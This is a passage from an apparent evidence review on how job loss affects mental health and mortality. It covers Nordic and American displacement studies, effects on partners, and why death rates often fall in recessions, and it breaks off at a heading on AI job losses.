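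Since the methods were the same, the difference probably comes from the countries or the surveys. One possible reason is the kind of job people return to. Wellbeing recovers more fully in a good job than in a poor one, according to What Works Wellbeing's *Unemployment, (Re)employment and Wellbeing*, a British summary of the evidence. In Denmark, people on fixed-term contracts were no less likely than unemployed people to receive psychiatric treatment, according to *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health*. A worker who goes from a permanent post to a string of short contracts may therefore seem scarred by past unemployment when the problem is the current job.

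The evidence from Taiwan and Australia does not settle the matter. Displaced Taiwanese workers were still seeing doctors more often years later, but their pay was also about 60% below its earlier level after a decade, partly because many had no job. The Australian workers recovered quickly, but Bargain and colleagues followed them for two years at most.

There is less evidence about people who never get a first job. What Works Wellbeing considers the loss of wellbeing and the potential for scarring greatest among the young and the long-term unemployed, which is a reason to take the hiring shortfall among 22-to-25-year-olds seriously. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), a meta-analysis of 104 studies, found that the link between unemployment and mental health differs between school-leavers and older workers.

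### Is it the money?

If a new job does restore mental health, the reason could be the pay or the other benefits of working. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued in 1981 that losing a job causes distress mainly because people lose these other benefits. People work to earn a living, but a job also gives them a structure to their time, contact with others, status, regular activity and a share in a collective purpose. Jahoda called these the latent benefits of work.

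David Fryer disagreed, arguing in 1986 that the main problem is lost income, because people who are short of money cannot plan ahead or control their own lives. He thought that people can organise their own days without an employer, and that they become distressed because they cannot afford to do what they want.

If Fryer is right, policy could prevent most of the harm by giving laid-off workers a generous and secure income, but if Jahoda is right, their mental health would decline even on full pay.

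Chan and colleagues describe a study by Creed and Macintyre (2001) that tested both theories among unemployed people in Australia. Financial strain predicted poor wellbeing better than any other factor in the study. Lack of status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but lack of social contact or regular activity did not. Both theories therefore seem partly right.

An obvious weakness of the test is that people were questioned only once. Depressed people may see their finances as more hopeless and their days as emptier than other people in the same situation would, so some of the link could be due to distress adding to strain.

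European studies cited by Chan and colleagues also support the result for social contact. In them, unemployed people saw friends and family about as much as anyone else did. When they did withdraw, it was mostly from clubs and from outings that cost money, so poverty may cause some of the loneliness of unemployment.

To separate the effect of work from that of pay, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues ran an experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh (*The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, 2022). They randomly assigned 745 people to a control group, weekly cash payments, or paid work of equal value. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash did. Two thirds of the work group were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

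This is the best evidence that work benefits people in ways that money does not, but it is weaker evidence of how large those benefits are. Refugees in a camp have very few other ways to fill a day, and gaining a temporary job is not the reverse of losing a career. A claims handler with a family, a house and a wide circle of friends may lose less of what Jahoda described, but much more income.

### The effect of reaching pension age

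Some unemployed people feel better when they become old enough to retire, even without finding a job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that unemployed Germans became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study that Chan and colleagues cite found that depression fell 23% once people passed their country's early retirement age, with no significant rise in government payments or social activity.

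Chan and colleagues suggest that losing a job hurts partly because of social norms. Healthy adults below pension age are expected to work, so those who don't may feel judged by others and may also judge themselves. People past retirement age generally no longer face this expectation.

But reaching pension age also brings an income that is secure for life, whereas unemployment benefits can run out or depend on looking for work. Pensioners no longer have to send applications and read rejections. Fryer would probably say that they have regained control of their lives. Even if their income stays the same at retirement, they may be much more confident about their future income, and these studies do not separate the effect of that confidence from relief at no longer having to explain why they are not working.

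Stigma probably still matters, because unemployment seems to hurt less when it is common. In Britain, Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployment lowered wellbeing less for people whose partner, other household members or regional peers of the same sex were also out of work. Better job prospects can't explain this, since jobs are harder to find where unemployment is high. For people who still had jobs, however, more unemployment around them sometimes lowered wellbeing.

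### Evidence that some people feel no worse

Unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but their mood during the day is often about the same. Knabe and colleagues (2010) attributed this to unemployed people having more free time, which many people enjoy more than work. For example, someone might rate eight hours of work at 4 out of 10 and eight hours of free time at 8, for an average of 6. After a layoff, worry might lower their rating of free time to 6. But all sixteen waking hours are now free, so their average would still be 6 even though they are less satisfied with their life.

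This is consistent with the evidence on depression, because few people who lose a job become depressed, and an average can stay the same while those few get worse. But it means studies of mood, life satisfaction and illness will produce different results for the same layoff.

Losing a bad job may improve health for a time. Hill and colleagues describe research on unexpected job loss in the Netherlands by Been, Suari-Andreu and Knoef (2024), who expected financial worry to worsen health and escape from a stressful job to improve it. They found more evidence for short-term improvement. Hill and colleagues note that Dutch workers have a larger safety net than Americans, and that studies in the United States do not usually find such gains.

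The result seems at odds with the Dutch finding that long-serving men over 45 were more likely to die after their firm closed. Both could be true if job loss is a relief to many people in the first months but does lasting damage to some, particularly older men with long careers at one firm. One of the results could also be wrong. In any case, a follow-up of only a few months could miss harm that takes years to develop.

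### What retirees and lottery winners add

Chan and colleagues' review, published in September 2026, is the most direct attempt to apply this research to AI. They compare unemployed people with others who do not work or do not need to, including retirees, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of Gulf states with guaranteed public jobs. They conclude that wellbeing without a job depends on whether people chose to stop working, whether they have other sources of the latent benefits of work, and what norms and safety nets surround them.

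The evidence consistently shows that people fare worse when they are out of work against their wishes. More than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, but the 20 to 30% of workers who feel they had no choice about retiring report worse mental and physical health than those who wanted to retire. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were also worse off than mothers who worked for the money but would rather have been at home.

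It is unclear how much of this is due to choice itself. Poor health often forces people to retire early, and researchers who adjust for health can only account for what they have measured. People who are unhappy in retirement are also more likely to describe it as forced. Lottery winners avoid these problems because they are picked by chance. In American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89% of them kept working, though many took more time off. This shows that most people who can afford to stop working would rather not stop completely, but not how those who did stop felt about it.

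The case for substitutes is the weakest of the three for displaced workers. Older people who volunteer for as little as an hour or two a week have better health and greater life satisfaction than those who don't. But healthy and sociable people are more likely to volunteer, and an hour a week seems unlikely to replace what a full-time job provided. Retirees also have a pension and a respectable reason for not working, which a 40-year-old former programmer lacks. Government-created jobs might be a closer substitute, and there is separate evidence on those.

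The evidence for norms and safety nets is stronger because some studies use events that people did not choose, such as reaching a particular birthday or a plant closing. Riumallo-Herl and colleagues (2014) found that plant closures during the Great Recession raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. Savings protected the Americans, but wealth made no difference in Europe. However, benefits, health insurance and attitudes to work all differ between the United States and Europe, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters. Meta-analyses disagree about safety nets. Paul and Moser found more harm in countries with weak unemployment protection, while *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* found that the amount of benefit made no difference.

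Chan and colleagues reasonably conclude that AI displacement would be hardest on those affected if it were uneven, because most people would still have jobs and the expectation to work would remain. If displacement became very widespread, the stigma of unemployment might fade, but jobs would be much harder to find. Finding a new job is the best-documented route to recovery, so it is far from clear that widespread unemployment would be easier to bear.

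The review's claim that cash payments such as a universal basic income would fall well short has weaker support. The refugee-camp experiment supports it, but the review leaves out the trials of basic income, partly because most participants were working. It also describes a study in which financial strain was the strongest predictor of distress. Money alone would probably not remove the harm of losing a job, but the evidence in the review is not enough to tell how much would remain.

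## Does losing a job raise the risk of death?

Losing a job probably raises the risk of death, at least for men who had worked steadily for one employer. Studies of official records in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States all found that men who lost their jobs in closures or mass layoffs were more likely to die in the following years than similar men who kept theirs. In the studies with the largest effects, the death rate roughly doubled in the first year and was still about 10% higher two decades later. Even a doubling means only a few additional deaths per thousand workers. There is much less evidence that job loss raises women's risk of death.

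### How long the higher risk lasts

The longest American record comes from Pennsylvania, where Sullivan and von Wachter followed 21,573 men, a third of whom lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the 1980s. They estimated this equation:

ln(pᵢₜ / (1 − pᵢₜ)) = βDᵢₜ + γXᵢ + terms for age and calendar year

Here pᵢₜ is the chance that man i dies in year t, given that he was alive at the end of the year before. Dᵢₜ equals 1 if he has already lost his job in a mass layoff and 0 otherwise. Xᵢ is the average and variability of his earnings in 1974–79. Because deaths are rare, e^β is almost exactly the hazard ratio.

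Sullivan and von Wachter also let the estimated effect of a layoff vary with the time since it happened, and added men born in the 1920s to the sample. For men who had worked in manufacturing, the hazard ratio was about 2.1 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and third, 1.2 from the fourth to the tenth, and 1.1 after that. These figures exclude men who died in the year of the layoff, because a man who dies while his firm is shrinking can be miscounted as laid off. Excluding them probably also misses some deaths that layoffs caused.

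The Danish figures show a similar pattern. Browning and Heinesen found that displaced men's risk of death was 84% higher in the year of the closure, 36% higher over the first four years, 17% over ten years and 10% over twenty. In their 2012 published version, the first-year increase is almost 80%, according to *Mortality morbidity and occupational decline*.

Zellers and colleagues studied 590,823 Finnish men and women. The hazard ratio of death for those who lost their jobs was 1.17 up to 2000, 1.14 up to 2005, 1.12 up to 2010 and 1.09 up to 2020.

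Sweden is a partial exception. Eliason and Storrie studied people who lost their jobs when workplaces closed in 1987 and 1988. Men's risk of death was 44% higher over the first four years, but the researchers found no increase after that. Their sample included men up to age 65, many of whom would have died within the next couple of decades anyway, which makes a lasting difference harder to detect.

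Additional deaths after a job loss can keep accumulating even as the relative risk falls. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2022) followed Finns aged 20 to 49 who were living with a partner when their workplace closed between 1991 and 1993. After five years, about 0.84% of the displaced men had died, compared with 0.70% of similar men, a ratio of 1.20. After twenty years, the figures were about 6.4% and 5.7%, a ratio of 1.12, but the number of additional deaths had grown from 14 to 69 per 10,000 displaced men. The ratio fell because deaths became more common in both groups as the men aged.

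In Denmark, total deaths among the displaced men were still higher than in the comparison group after twenty years. If layoffs only hastened the deaths of men who were already very ill, the displaced men would soon have had fewer deaths than the comparison group, and the totals would have evened out within a few years.

These estimates are probably somewhat too high because, unlike the Dutch study, they don't control for each firm's past death rate. But the bias would have to be much larger to account for the whole effect in the first years.

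### The number of additional deaths

The table converts the main estimates into additional deaths per 100,000 displaced workers.

Some rows need an assumption. In Denmark, 1,368 of every 100,000 displaced men died within four years, and a 36% higher risk implies that about 1,006 of them would have died even if they had kept their jobs. The Swedish row applies the 44% increase to that Danish baseline. The row for Finland up to 2020 uses the 15.8% of the whole sample who died.

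The last row comes from a different kind of study, *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022* (Yu, Kezios and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a survey that has followed 7,234 Americans since they were young, and counted layoffs up to 2012 and deaths over the next ten years.

| Who lost the job | Study | Time span | Additional deaths per 100,000 displaced workers |
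|---|---|---|---|
| Men, Pennsylvania | Sullivan and von Wachter | 1987 to 2006 | About 110 a year, or roughly 2,000 in total |
| Men, Denmark | Browning and Heinesen | 4 years | About 360 |
| Men, Sweden | Eliason and Storrie | 4 years | About 440 |
| Men aged 45 to 59, Netherlands | Bloemen and colleagues | 5 years | 600 |
| Men aged 20 to 49 with a partner, Finland | Gathmann and colleagues | 5 years | 140, plus 100 among their partners |
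| The same men | Gathmann and colleagues | 20 years | 690, plus 410 among their partners |
| Women aged 20 to 49 with a partner, Finland | Gathmann and colleagues | 20 years | 50, which could be chance |
| Men and women aged 25 to 55, Finland | Zellers and colleagues | Until 2020 | About 1,300 |
| Men and women laid off once, United States | Yu and colleagues | 10 years | About 1,900 |

Much of the variation comes from age and the length of the follow-up. Over twenty years, the Pennsylvania figure for men is three times the Finnish one, but the Pennsylvania men were older during those years, so more of them would have died anyway. The relative increases are close, at about 15% and 12%.

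The American survey estimate is the least certain, with a margin of error from about 110 to 3,600 deaths. It also includes people whose employers may have laid them off because they were ill. It is best read as a sign that the association still exists among Americans who worked through the 1990s and 2000s.

Even the larger estimates imply that most people who lose a job do not die as a result. In Gathmann and colleagues' study, about 936 of every 1,000 displaced men were alive twenty years later, compared with about 943 of every 1,000 men in the comparison group.

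### What people die of

Suicide accounts for a small part of the additional deaths. Before adjustment for differences between the groups, the Danish records show 480 more deaths per 100,000 men over four years among displaced men than in the comparison group. Circulatory disease, mainly heart attacks and strokes, contributed to 271 of these, cancer to 89, alcohol-related disease to 63 and suicide to 55, or about one in nine. A death can have more than one recorded cause, so the categories overlap.

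Within four years, 106 of every 100,000 displaced Danish men died by suicide, compared with 51 in the comparison group. That is about one additional suicide for every 1,800 displaced men. The risk is highest in the first year, when the weighted comparison implies about 35 additional suicides per 100,000, or one for every 2,900 men. Losing a job would be only one of several causes in any of these deaths, and more than 99.8% of the displaced men did not die by suicide in those four years.

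In Sweden, suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled in the short run among men and women who lost their jobs. Because far fewer women than men die by suicide, a doubling of suicides adds fewer deaths among women.

Zellers and colleagues had enough deaths in their data to track causes over three decades. Deaths from suicide, alcohol, accidents and violence were already more common among displaced Finns by 2000 and remained so in every longer follow-up. Deaths from cancer and from ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, became clearly more common only in the follow-ups to 2010 and 2020. One would expect this pattern if a layoff affects drinking and despair at once but takes years to damage the arteries or lungs.

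Not all the evidence on heart disease fits that sequence. Browning and Heinesen found a large rise in circulatory deaths straight after a closure. In the other Finnish study, displaced men were 44% more likely than the comparison group to die of heart disease within five years. Heart disease accounted for about 254 of the 690 additional deaths per 100,000 men over twenty years. Acute stress might trigger a heart attack in a man whose arteries are already diseased, so an early rise is plausible. Zellers and colleagues included women and older workers and used a narrower definition of heart disease, which may be why they found no early rise. Heart deaths among men probably rise early and stay higher for a long time.

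Displaced Danish men were more likely to die of circulatory disease, but no more likely to be admitted to hospital with it. Some people die of a heart attack before they reach a hospital, and Gathmann and colleagues suggest that displaced workers may also be less likely to seek treatment. A study that relied on hospital admissions would miss such deaths.

Smoking probably explains much of the later increase in cancer. By 2020, displaced Finns were 21% more likely to have died of lung cancer and 21% more likely to have died of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that smoking often causes. Over twenty years, Browning and Heinesen found an increase in deaths from smoking-related cancers, but not in cancer deaths overall. Other research has found that people smoke more after losing a job, though the displaced workers may also have included more smokers to begin with.

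The evidence on alcohol is fairly consistent. In Finland, hospital admissions for alcohol-related illness or a suicide attempt rose by 19% among displaced men over five years, from about 9 to 11 per 1,000. *Alcohol related morbidity and mortality following involuntary job loss* (2015), a Swedish study of plant closures, also found an increase, though smaller than earlier research had suggested. In that study, alcohol problems took different forms in men and women.

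Much less is known about drug deaths. Earlier Finnish research found that unemployment may cause some of them, but the large studies of closures do not report overdoses separately. Sullivan and von Wachter had dates of death for the Pennsylvania men but not causes. This gap is serious for the United States, where overdoses now kill far more people than when those men lost their jobs. If layoffs lead to more overdoses today, the Pennsylvania estimate would be too low for current American workers.

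### How much of it is lost pay?

Displaced men in Pennsylvania earned about 40% less than expected in the year after the layoff and still about 15% less eleven years later. Among all the men in the sample, those who had earned 10% more in the 1970s had about a 5% lower death rate. If that relationship also holds for losses, a lasting pay cut of 15 to 20% would raise the death rate by 7.5 to 10%. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that this is between half and three quarters of the long-run increase they found. Less predictable earnings could explain some of the rest.

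They also found that once they accounted for how much each man's pay had changed, displaced men were no more likely to die than the others. This fits the explanation that lost income caused the extra deaths, but depression could produce the same result. A man who becomes depressed after a layoff may both earn less and die sooner, and adjusting for pay could then make his death look like an effect of lower pay.

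To reduce this problem, Sullivan and von Wachter compared groups of men instead of individuals. For example, men who had worked for unusually large or well-paying employers tend to lose more pay when they have to find a new job, whatever their health. Deaths rose more in groups with larger predicted losses, but the link was 40 to 50% weaker than among individuals. Lower pay therefore probably causes some of the extra deaths, though fewer than the simple calculation suggests.

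Money seems to matter less in Finland. Gathmann and colleagues repeated the calculation for men who had lost 17% of their earnings over five years. The loss would predict a 4.6% rise in deaths, less than a quarter of the 20% rise that occurred. The Finnish men lost about the same share of their pay as the Americans, but they kept their health care, and public benefits replaced part of the loss. Both calculations treat the whole link between pay and death as cause and effect, although poor health also lowers pay, so they are more likely to overstate than understate the role of money.

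### Age and seniority

The relative increase in risk is larger for younger workers. Two to three years after a layoff, the Pennsylvania results imply a hazard ratio of about 2.2 for a man of 45 or younger and 1.5 for a man in his late fifties. In Finland the increase was also largest for the youngest workers, born between 1959 and 1969. *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality* (Song and Lim, 2020) found the same pattern in a survey of 3,494 workers from China's state-owned enterprises, which laid off huge numbers of workers. The hazard ratio was 2.5 for people who lost their jobs in their thirties and 1.8 for those who lost them in their forties, although the second figure is less certain.

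Job loss can cause fewer extra deaths in a group with a larger ratio if that group's usual death rate is lower. Suppose that 200 of every 100,000 men aged 40 usually die in a year, and 1,200 of every 100,000 men aged 58. At the Pennsylvania ratios, job loss would add about 240 deaths per 100,000 among the younger men and about 600 among the older ones. For men who lost their jobs after 60, the long-run effect was close to zero, perhaps because they could soon draw a pension.

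Younger men also have more years to lose. Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that a man who loses his job at 40 can expect to live a year and a half less, to 75.2 instead of 76.7. The estimate assumes that his death rate stays higher for the rest of his life, which nobody had observed, because many of the men were still alive when the study ended.

The loss is much smaller if we count only deaths that have already happened. The displaced Finnish men who died within twenty years died at 54 on average, about 21 years earlier than expected. With 69 additional deaths per 10,000 men, that is about 1,450 years of life lost per 10,000 men, or between seven and eight weeks per man. (The 2022 draft gives this total for 1,000 men, which must be a mistake.) Most displaced workers lose no time and a few lose decades, so neither average describes a typical worker.

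There is less evidence on seniority, and it is mixed. In Pennsylvania, requiring six years with the same employer rather than three made little difference to the estimate once the researchers accounted for age. But the Dutch estimate fell sharply when the sample included men who had spent less time at the firm.

In Finland, the increase in the risk of death also depended on the year people lost their jobs. It was largest for those who lost them in 1990 or 1991, and there was no increase for those who lost them in 1994. People who lost their jobs early in the slump had to look for work while unemployment was climbing, which fits the Danish finding that closures do more harm where local unemployment is high. But the education gap between displaced workers and others also changed. In 1990, 20% of displaced workers had a university-level education, compared with 25% of the others, while in 1994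 the shares were almost equal. The statistical model adjusts for education, but perhaps not for everything associated with it.

An occupation can also shrink slowly, with few mass layoffs, which may be closer to what AI will do to some kinds of office work. *Mortality, morbidity, and occupational decline* (Hernnäs, 2023) found that Swedes who worked in 1985 in occupations that later declined had a 5 to 11% higher risk of death over the next 30 years than similar workers in other occupations. Many of them presumably never lost a job. The comparison is less convincing than one based on plant closures, because people choose their occupations and declining ones may attract less healthy workers, but it suggests that gradual decline may also be harmful.

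### Women and partners

The most surprising result in this research is that the partners of men who lose their jobs are also more likely to die. In the version of their study published in 2025, Gathmann and colleagues report 1,100 additional deaths for every 100,000 displaced men, with 40% of those deaths among the men's partners. When a woman lost her job, neither she nor her partner was more likely to die.

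The researchers tested several explanations. Couples often work in the same town or industry, so the partners of displaced men might have lost their own jobs in the same slump. Some did, but accounting for this hardly changed the result. Overwork was not the reason either, as partners' earnings rose by at most about 3%. Bereavement did not explain the result. People whose partner died were more likely to die themselves, but this was as true of men as of women, and accounting for it did not remove the difference between the effects of men's and women's job losses. Couples were more likely to separate in the second year after a man lost his job, but not later, and the pattern was similar when a woman lost hers.

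Women lost about the same share of their pay as men, around 31% in the second year compared with 33%. Men earned more, so their families lost more money. Even so, the man's lost earnings could account for only 10 to 12% of the additional deaths among partners.

Men might also have had more dangerous or stressful careers that left them less able to cope with a layoff. To check this, Gathmann and colleagues gave more weight to women whose education, experience and occupation resembled men's. With this weighting, women were still no more likely to die after losing their jobs.

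The remaining explanation is psychological. Losing a job may be a heavier blow to men because they and others expect them to provide for a family. The results by type of couple only partly support this. If it were right, men who earned most of the household's income should have suffered most, but they did not. The partners of men who lost jobs did fare worse in more traditional couples, but partners with dependent children at home showed no increase in deaths. Gathmann and colleagues suggest that children help women cope, but they could not test why.

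The finding for displaced men is well supported, since it agrees with results from other countries. The finding for their partners is less certain. It comes from one country during one severe slump, it became statistically clear only eight years after the closure, and it was weaker when men lost their jobs in mass layoffs instead of closures. No particular cause of death was clearly more common among the partners. This could reflect a real effect spread over many causes, or a difference between the couples that the records do not capture.

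It is also uncertain whether women are unaffected. The Swedish study found no overall increase in women's deaths, in line with the Finnish results, but it did find more suicides and alcohol-related deaths among women. Zellers and colleagues report a smaller effect for women than for men, and Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the sexes in the United States. The Pennsylvania and Danish studies included only men.

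Most of the women in the Nordic studies lost their jobs in the 1980s or 1990s, in countries with public health care, and usually earned less than their partners. An American woman who is her family's main earner and gets health insurance through her employer would lose much more if she lost her job.

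## If job loss kills, why do death rates often fall in recessions?

In the United States, death rates have usually fallen when unemployment has risen, a pattern called pro-cyclical mortality. This can happen even if losing a job raises a person's risk of death, because displaced workers are a small part of the population and a recession changes conditions for everybody else too.

### How economists found the pattern

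Early work by Harvey Brenner, a public health researcher, suggested that death rates rose as the economy worsened, according to UHERO, an economic research group at the University of Hawaii. The health economist Christopher Ruhm found problems with Brenner's methods and got the opposite result after correcting them. Ruhm's *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000) found that total deaths rose and fell with the economy, as did eight of the ten causes of death he examined. Suicide was an important exception. Smoking and obesity also increased when the economy strengthened.

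Studies of this kind usually compare US states to test whether the death rate fell more where unemployment rose more, after allowing for each state's usual death rate and for anything that affected the whole country that year. In a typical estimate by Ruhm, cited in *Why Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* by Miller and colleagues, the death rate falls by 0.54% when unemployment rises by one percentage point.

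By the 2000s the pattern had weakened in the United States, and a study of nearly three dozen countries over 200 years concluded that small recessions go with fewer deaths but large ones with more. In 2023, Amy Finkelstein and her co-authors asked more than 300 experts how the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 had affected the US death rate. Half thought the recession had raised the rate, and only 27% thought it had lowered it.

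### The Great Recession

Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025), in *Lives Versus Livelihoods*, divided the United States into 741 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that roughly match local labour markets. Between 2007 and 2009 unemployment rose by 6.7 points in the hardest-hit quarter of zones and by 2.9 points in the least-hit quarter. They used the same kind of event-study equation as the studies of layoffs, but with places instead of workers:

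ln(mₐₜ) = αₐ + γₜ + βₜSₐ + εₐₜ

Here mₐₜ is the age-adjusted death rate in zone a in year t, and Sₐ is the rise in the zone's unemployment rate between 2007 and 2009. The terms αₐ and γₜ account for the zone's usual death rate and for nationwide changes. The coefficients of interest, βₜ, measure how much the death rate had changed since 2006 for each additional point of unemployment.

In 2007–09, the death rate fell by 0.50% for each percentage point that unemployment rose. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points on average, which implies a 2.3% fall in the death rate, or about two years of normal improvement. If that fall lasted ten years, one in 25 people aged 55 would gain an extra year of life. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate a similar fall of 0.58% per point for 2010–16, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1.2% to a rise of 0.1%. The early fall is well established, and it probably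 lasted.

Death rates fell by similar percentages at all adult ages. About three quarters of the avoided deaths were among people aged 65 and over, because most deaths occur at those ages. Heart and circulatory disease accounted for nearly half of the avoided deaths, and motor vehicle accidents for 7%. The entire decline was among people with no more than a high school diploma, whose death rate fell by 0.80% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment in 2007–09. The death rate among more educated people hardly changed.

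People may have left the hardest-hit places without the official population estimates recording it, in which case deaths would have fallen simply because fewer people lived there. But deaths from cancer did not change, which counts against this explanation. Finkelstein and colleagues also used the records of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to follow people according to where they lived in 2003. Measured this way, the death rate fell by 0.37% per point instead of 0.51%. The difference could be due to chance, but the true effect may be somewhat smaller than 0.51%.

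Comparing places also cannot detect anything that happened everywhere, such as harm from the stock market crash or a general rise in anxiety. The US death rate fell more slowly after the recession than before it. If the recession caused some of that slowdown, its net benefit was smaller than 2.3%.

### Why fewer people died

Extra free time for the unemployed is unlikely to be the main reason death rates fall. Most of the avoided deaths were among older people, whose incomes the local slump hardly affected. Exercising more or giving up smoking would also take years to have its full effect, but deaths fell at once.

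Finkelstein and colleagues found better evidence for cleaner air. Factories, power stations and traffic produce fine particles known as PM2.5, which are small enough to pass through the lungs into the blood. In 2007–09 the concentration of these particles fell by 0.14 micrograms per cubic metre for each point of unemployment, from a national average of 10.5. Finkelstein and colleagues estimated in three ways how many of the avoided deaths this explains:

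- Earlier research on how daily pollution affects deaths among older people implies 17 to 35%. This assumes that a year of cleaner air does 365 times as much good as one day.
- Comparing places with the same change in air quality reduces the effect of unemployment from 0.50% to 0.39%, so air explains about a fifth. Errors in measuring pollution would make this figure too low.
- Using only the changes in air quality that came from recessions in upwind counties, cleaner air could explain the entire fall.

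Air quality probably matters, but estimates of its share of the fall in deaths range from a fifth to all of it, so much of the fall may have other causes. Better care could also play a part, since nursing homes find it easier to recruit when other jobs are scarce. An earlier study found this effect, but Finkelstein and colleagues found no increase in the number or skills of nursing home staff.

*Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) splits the Great Recession's job losses by industry. For each one-point fall in the share of people working, the death rate rose by 1.4% if the lost jobs were in manufacturing, but fell by 1.1% if they were in other industries. Only about 15% of the jobs lost in the recession were in manufacturing, so the overall death rate fell. The rise in deaths after manufacturing losses is hard to explain by cleaner air alone, since one would then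 expect factory closures to save the most lives. The researchers do not know why manufacturing is different, but suggest that its workers may lose more because their jobs were better than any they can find afterwards.

### How both findings can be true

Suppose a recession as severe as the Great Recession occurs in a population of one million, where 8,000 people normally die each year, 5,800 of them aged 65 or over. If the death rate falls by 2.3%, 184 fewer people die that year. About half a million people are in the labour force, so a 4.6-point rise in unemployment adds 23,000 unemployed people. Assume that 20,000 workers are displaced and that 80 of them would normally have died in the next year. Assume also that job loss doubles their risk of death, which is the top of the range that Sullivan and von Wachter found for the first years after a layoff.

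The recession must then prevent 264 deaths in other ways to produce a net fall of 184. Preventing that many requires a 3.3% reduction in everyone's risk of dying.

| Group | People | Usual deaths in a year | Added by job loss | Avoided through wider effects | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | 20,000 | 80 | +80 | −5 | +75 |
| Other people under 65 | 860,000 | 2,120 | 0 | −69 | −69 |
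| People aged 65 and over | 120,000 | 5,800 | 0 | −190 | −190 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | +80 | −264 | −184 |

A small drop in the risk of death across a million people outweighs a large rise among the 20,000 who lose their jobs, mainly because the million includes older people, who are much more likely to die in any year.

The example easily accounts for the fall in total deaths, but not for the pattern among people under 65. Their deaths rise by 6 in the table, whereas Finkelstein and colleagues found that death rates fell at working ages too. The table's assumptions about displaced workers are probably too pessimistic. Unemployment also rises because employers hire fewer people, so the number who lost long-held jobs may be far below 20,000. If it were 10,000 and their risk rose by 50%, job loss would add 20 deaths. The wider effects would then need to reduce everyone's risk by only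 2.5%, and deaths among people under 65 would fall by about 37, or 1.7%.

An appendix to *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, makes a similar adjustment for a typical, milder recession, which reduces deaths by 1.5%. The model assumes that displacement raises a long-serving worker's death rate by 21% for life, and that a quarter of workers have been displaced. The recession's other effects must then reduce deaths by 3.5%. A recession that displaced unusually many long-serving workers might therefore reduce deaths by less, or even increase them.

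Tapia Granados, House and colleagues found both effects in the same data. In *Individual Joblessness, Contextual Unemployment, and Mortality Risk*, they report that being jobless strongly raised a person's own risk of death, while periods of high unemployment moderately lowered the risk for the whole population.

However, *Unemployment and Mortality*, which followed more than 16,000 Americans, found that a one-percentage-point rise in local unemployment was associated with a 6% higher risk of death within a year for working-age men, and little or no change for older people. Deaths among displaced workers alone could not explain this, because if one more man in every hundred loses his job and his risk doubles, the average risk rises by only 1%. Either high unemployment also harms many men who keep their jobs, or places with high unemployment were unhealthier for other reasons.

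### Suicide and drug deaths

Earlier studies found suicide rising in downturns more often than any other cause of death. Finkelstein and colleagues instead found that suicides fell modestly in 2007–09 and further in 2010–16, by 1.7% per percentage point of unemployment. They found no statistically significant increase in any cause of death. Accidental drug poisoning deaths came closest, rising by 1.4% per point in 2007–09, with a margin of error that just includes zero. These deaths fell in 2010–16, though this could also be chance.

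The fall in suicides is surprising, because harm to displaced workers should show up most clearly in total suicides. The Danish study of plant closures implies about 35 additional suicides per 100,000 displaced men in the first year, or 7 among 20,000 workers if the same rate applies to women. At the US rate of the time, about 110 people in a population of one million would die by suicide in a normal year, so 7 more would be a rise of about 6%, whereas the 80 additional deaths in the table add only 1% to deaths from all causes.

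Part of the disagreement may come from timing. Earlier studies compared suicides with unemployment in the same year, while Finkelstein and colleagues followed places for a decade after a single shock. In Denmark the additional risk was highest in the first year, so a fall in later years does not contradict that finding. Severity may matter too. In later work on economic crises, Ruhm found that the usual rise in suicides is roughly cancelled out in severe recessions. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that cleaner air may have reduced suicides, since other research links pollution to poorer mental health. This is speculative, and their method would miss any rise in suicides that was the same across the country.

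It is therefore unsettled whether suicides in the whole population rise or fall during a recession. Even if they clearly fell, displaced workers could still be at greater risk.

### What the avoided deaths are worth

Economists measure the welfare cost of recessions by the share of their spending people would give up to avoid them. Finkelstein and colleagues calculated this share with and without the avoided deaths. A 45-year-old would give up 2.00% of annual spending to avoid all future recessions if recessions had no effect on death rates, but 0.91% once the avoided deaths are included. For a 35-year-old, the share falls from 2.36% to 1.63%. From about age 55, people are better off with recessions than without them.

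The approximate formula is:

cost with avoided deaths ≈ cost without them − dT × (V/c)

Here dT is the percentage by which a recession lengthens remaining life, V is the value of a year of life and c is annual spending. *Corrigendum for "Lives vs. Livelihoods"* (2026) removes a mistaken term from the published formula. The results did not change, because the researchers had calculated them from the full model.

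The main estimates value a year of life at $250,000, or five times annual spending. A recession like that of 2007–09 lengthens remaining life by 0.36% at age 65, which is worth about 1.8% of annual spending. At age 35, the gain is only 0.037%, worth about 0.2%. If a year of life is worth $100,000 instead, the avoided deaths reduce the recession's cost to a 35-year-old by 0.30 percentage points rather than 0.73.

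The calculation leaves out distress, lower job satisfaction and the career damage to people who enter the labour market in a recession. It also averages over people with very different experiences. When Finkelstein and colleagues allowed for the additional deaths among displaced workers, the estimated loss from recessions was about twice as large for those workers as for people who never lost a job.

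### Would AI job losses also reduce deaths?

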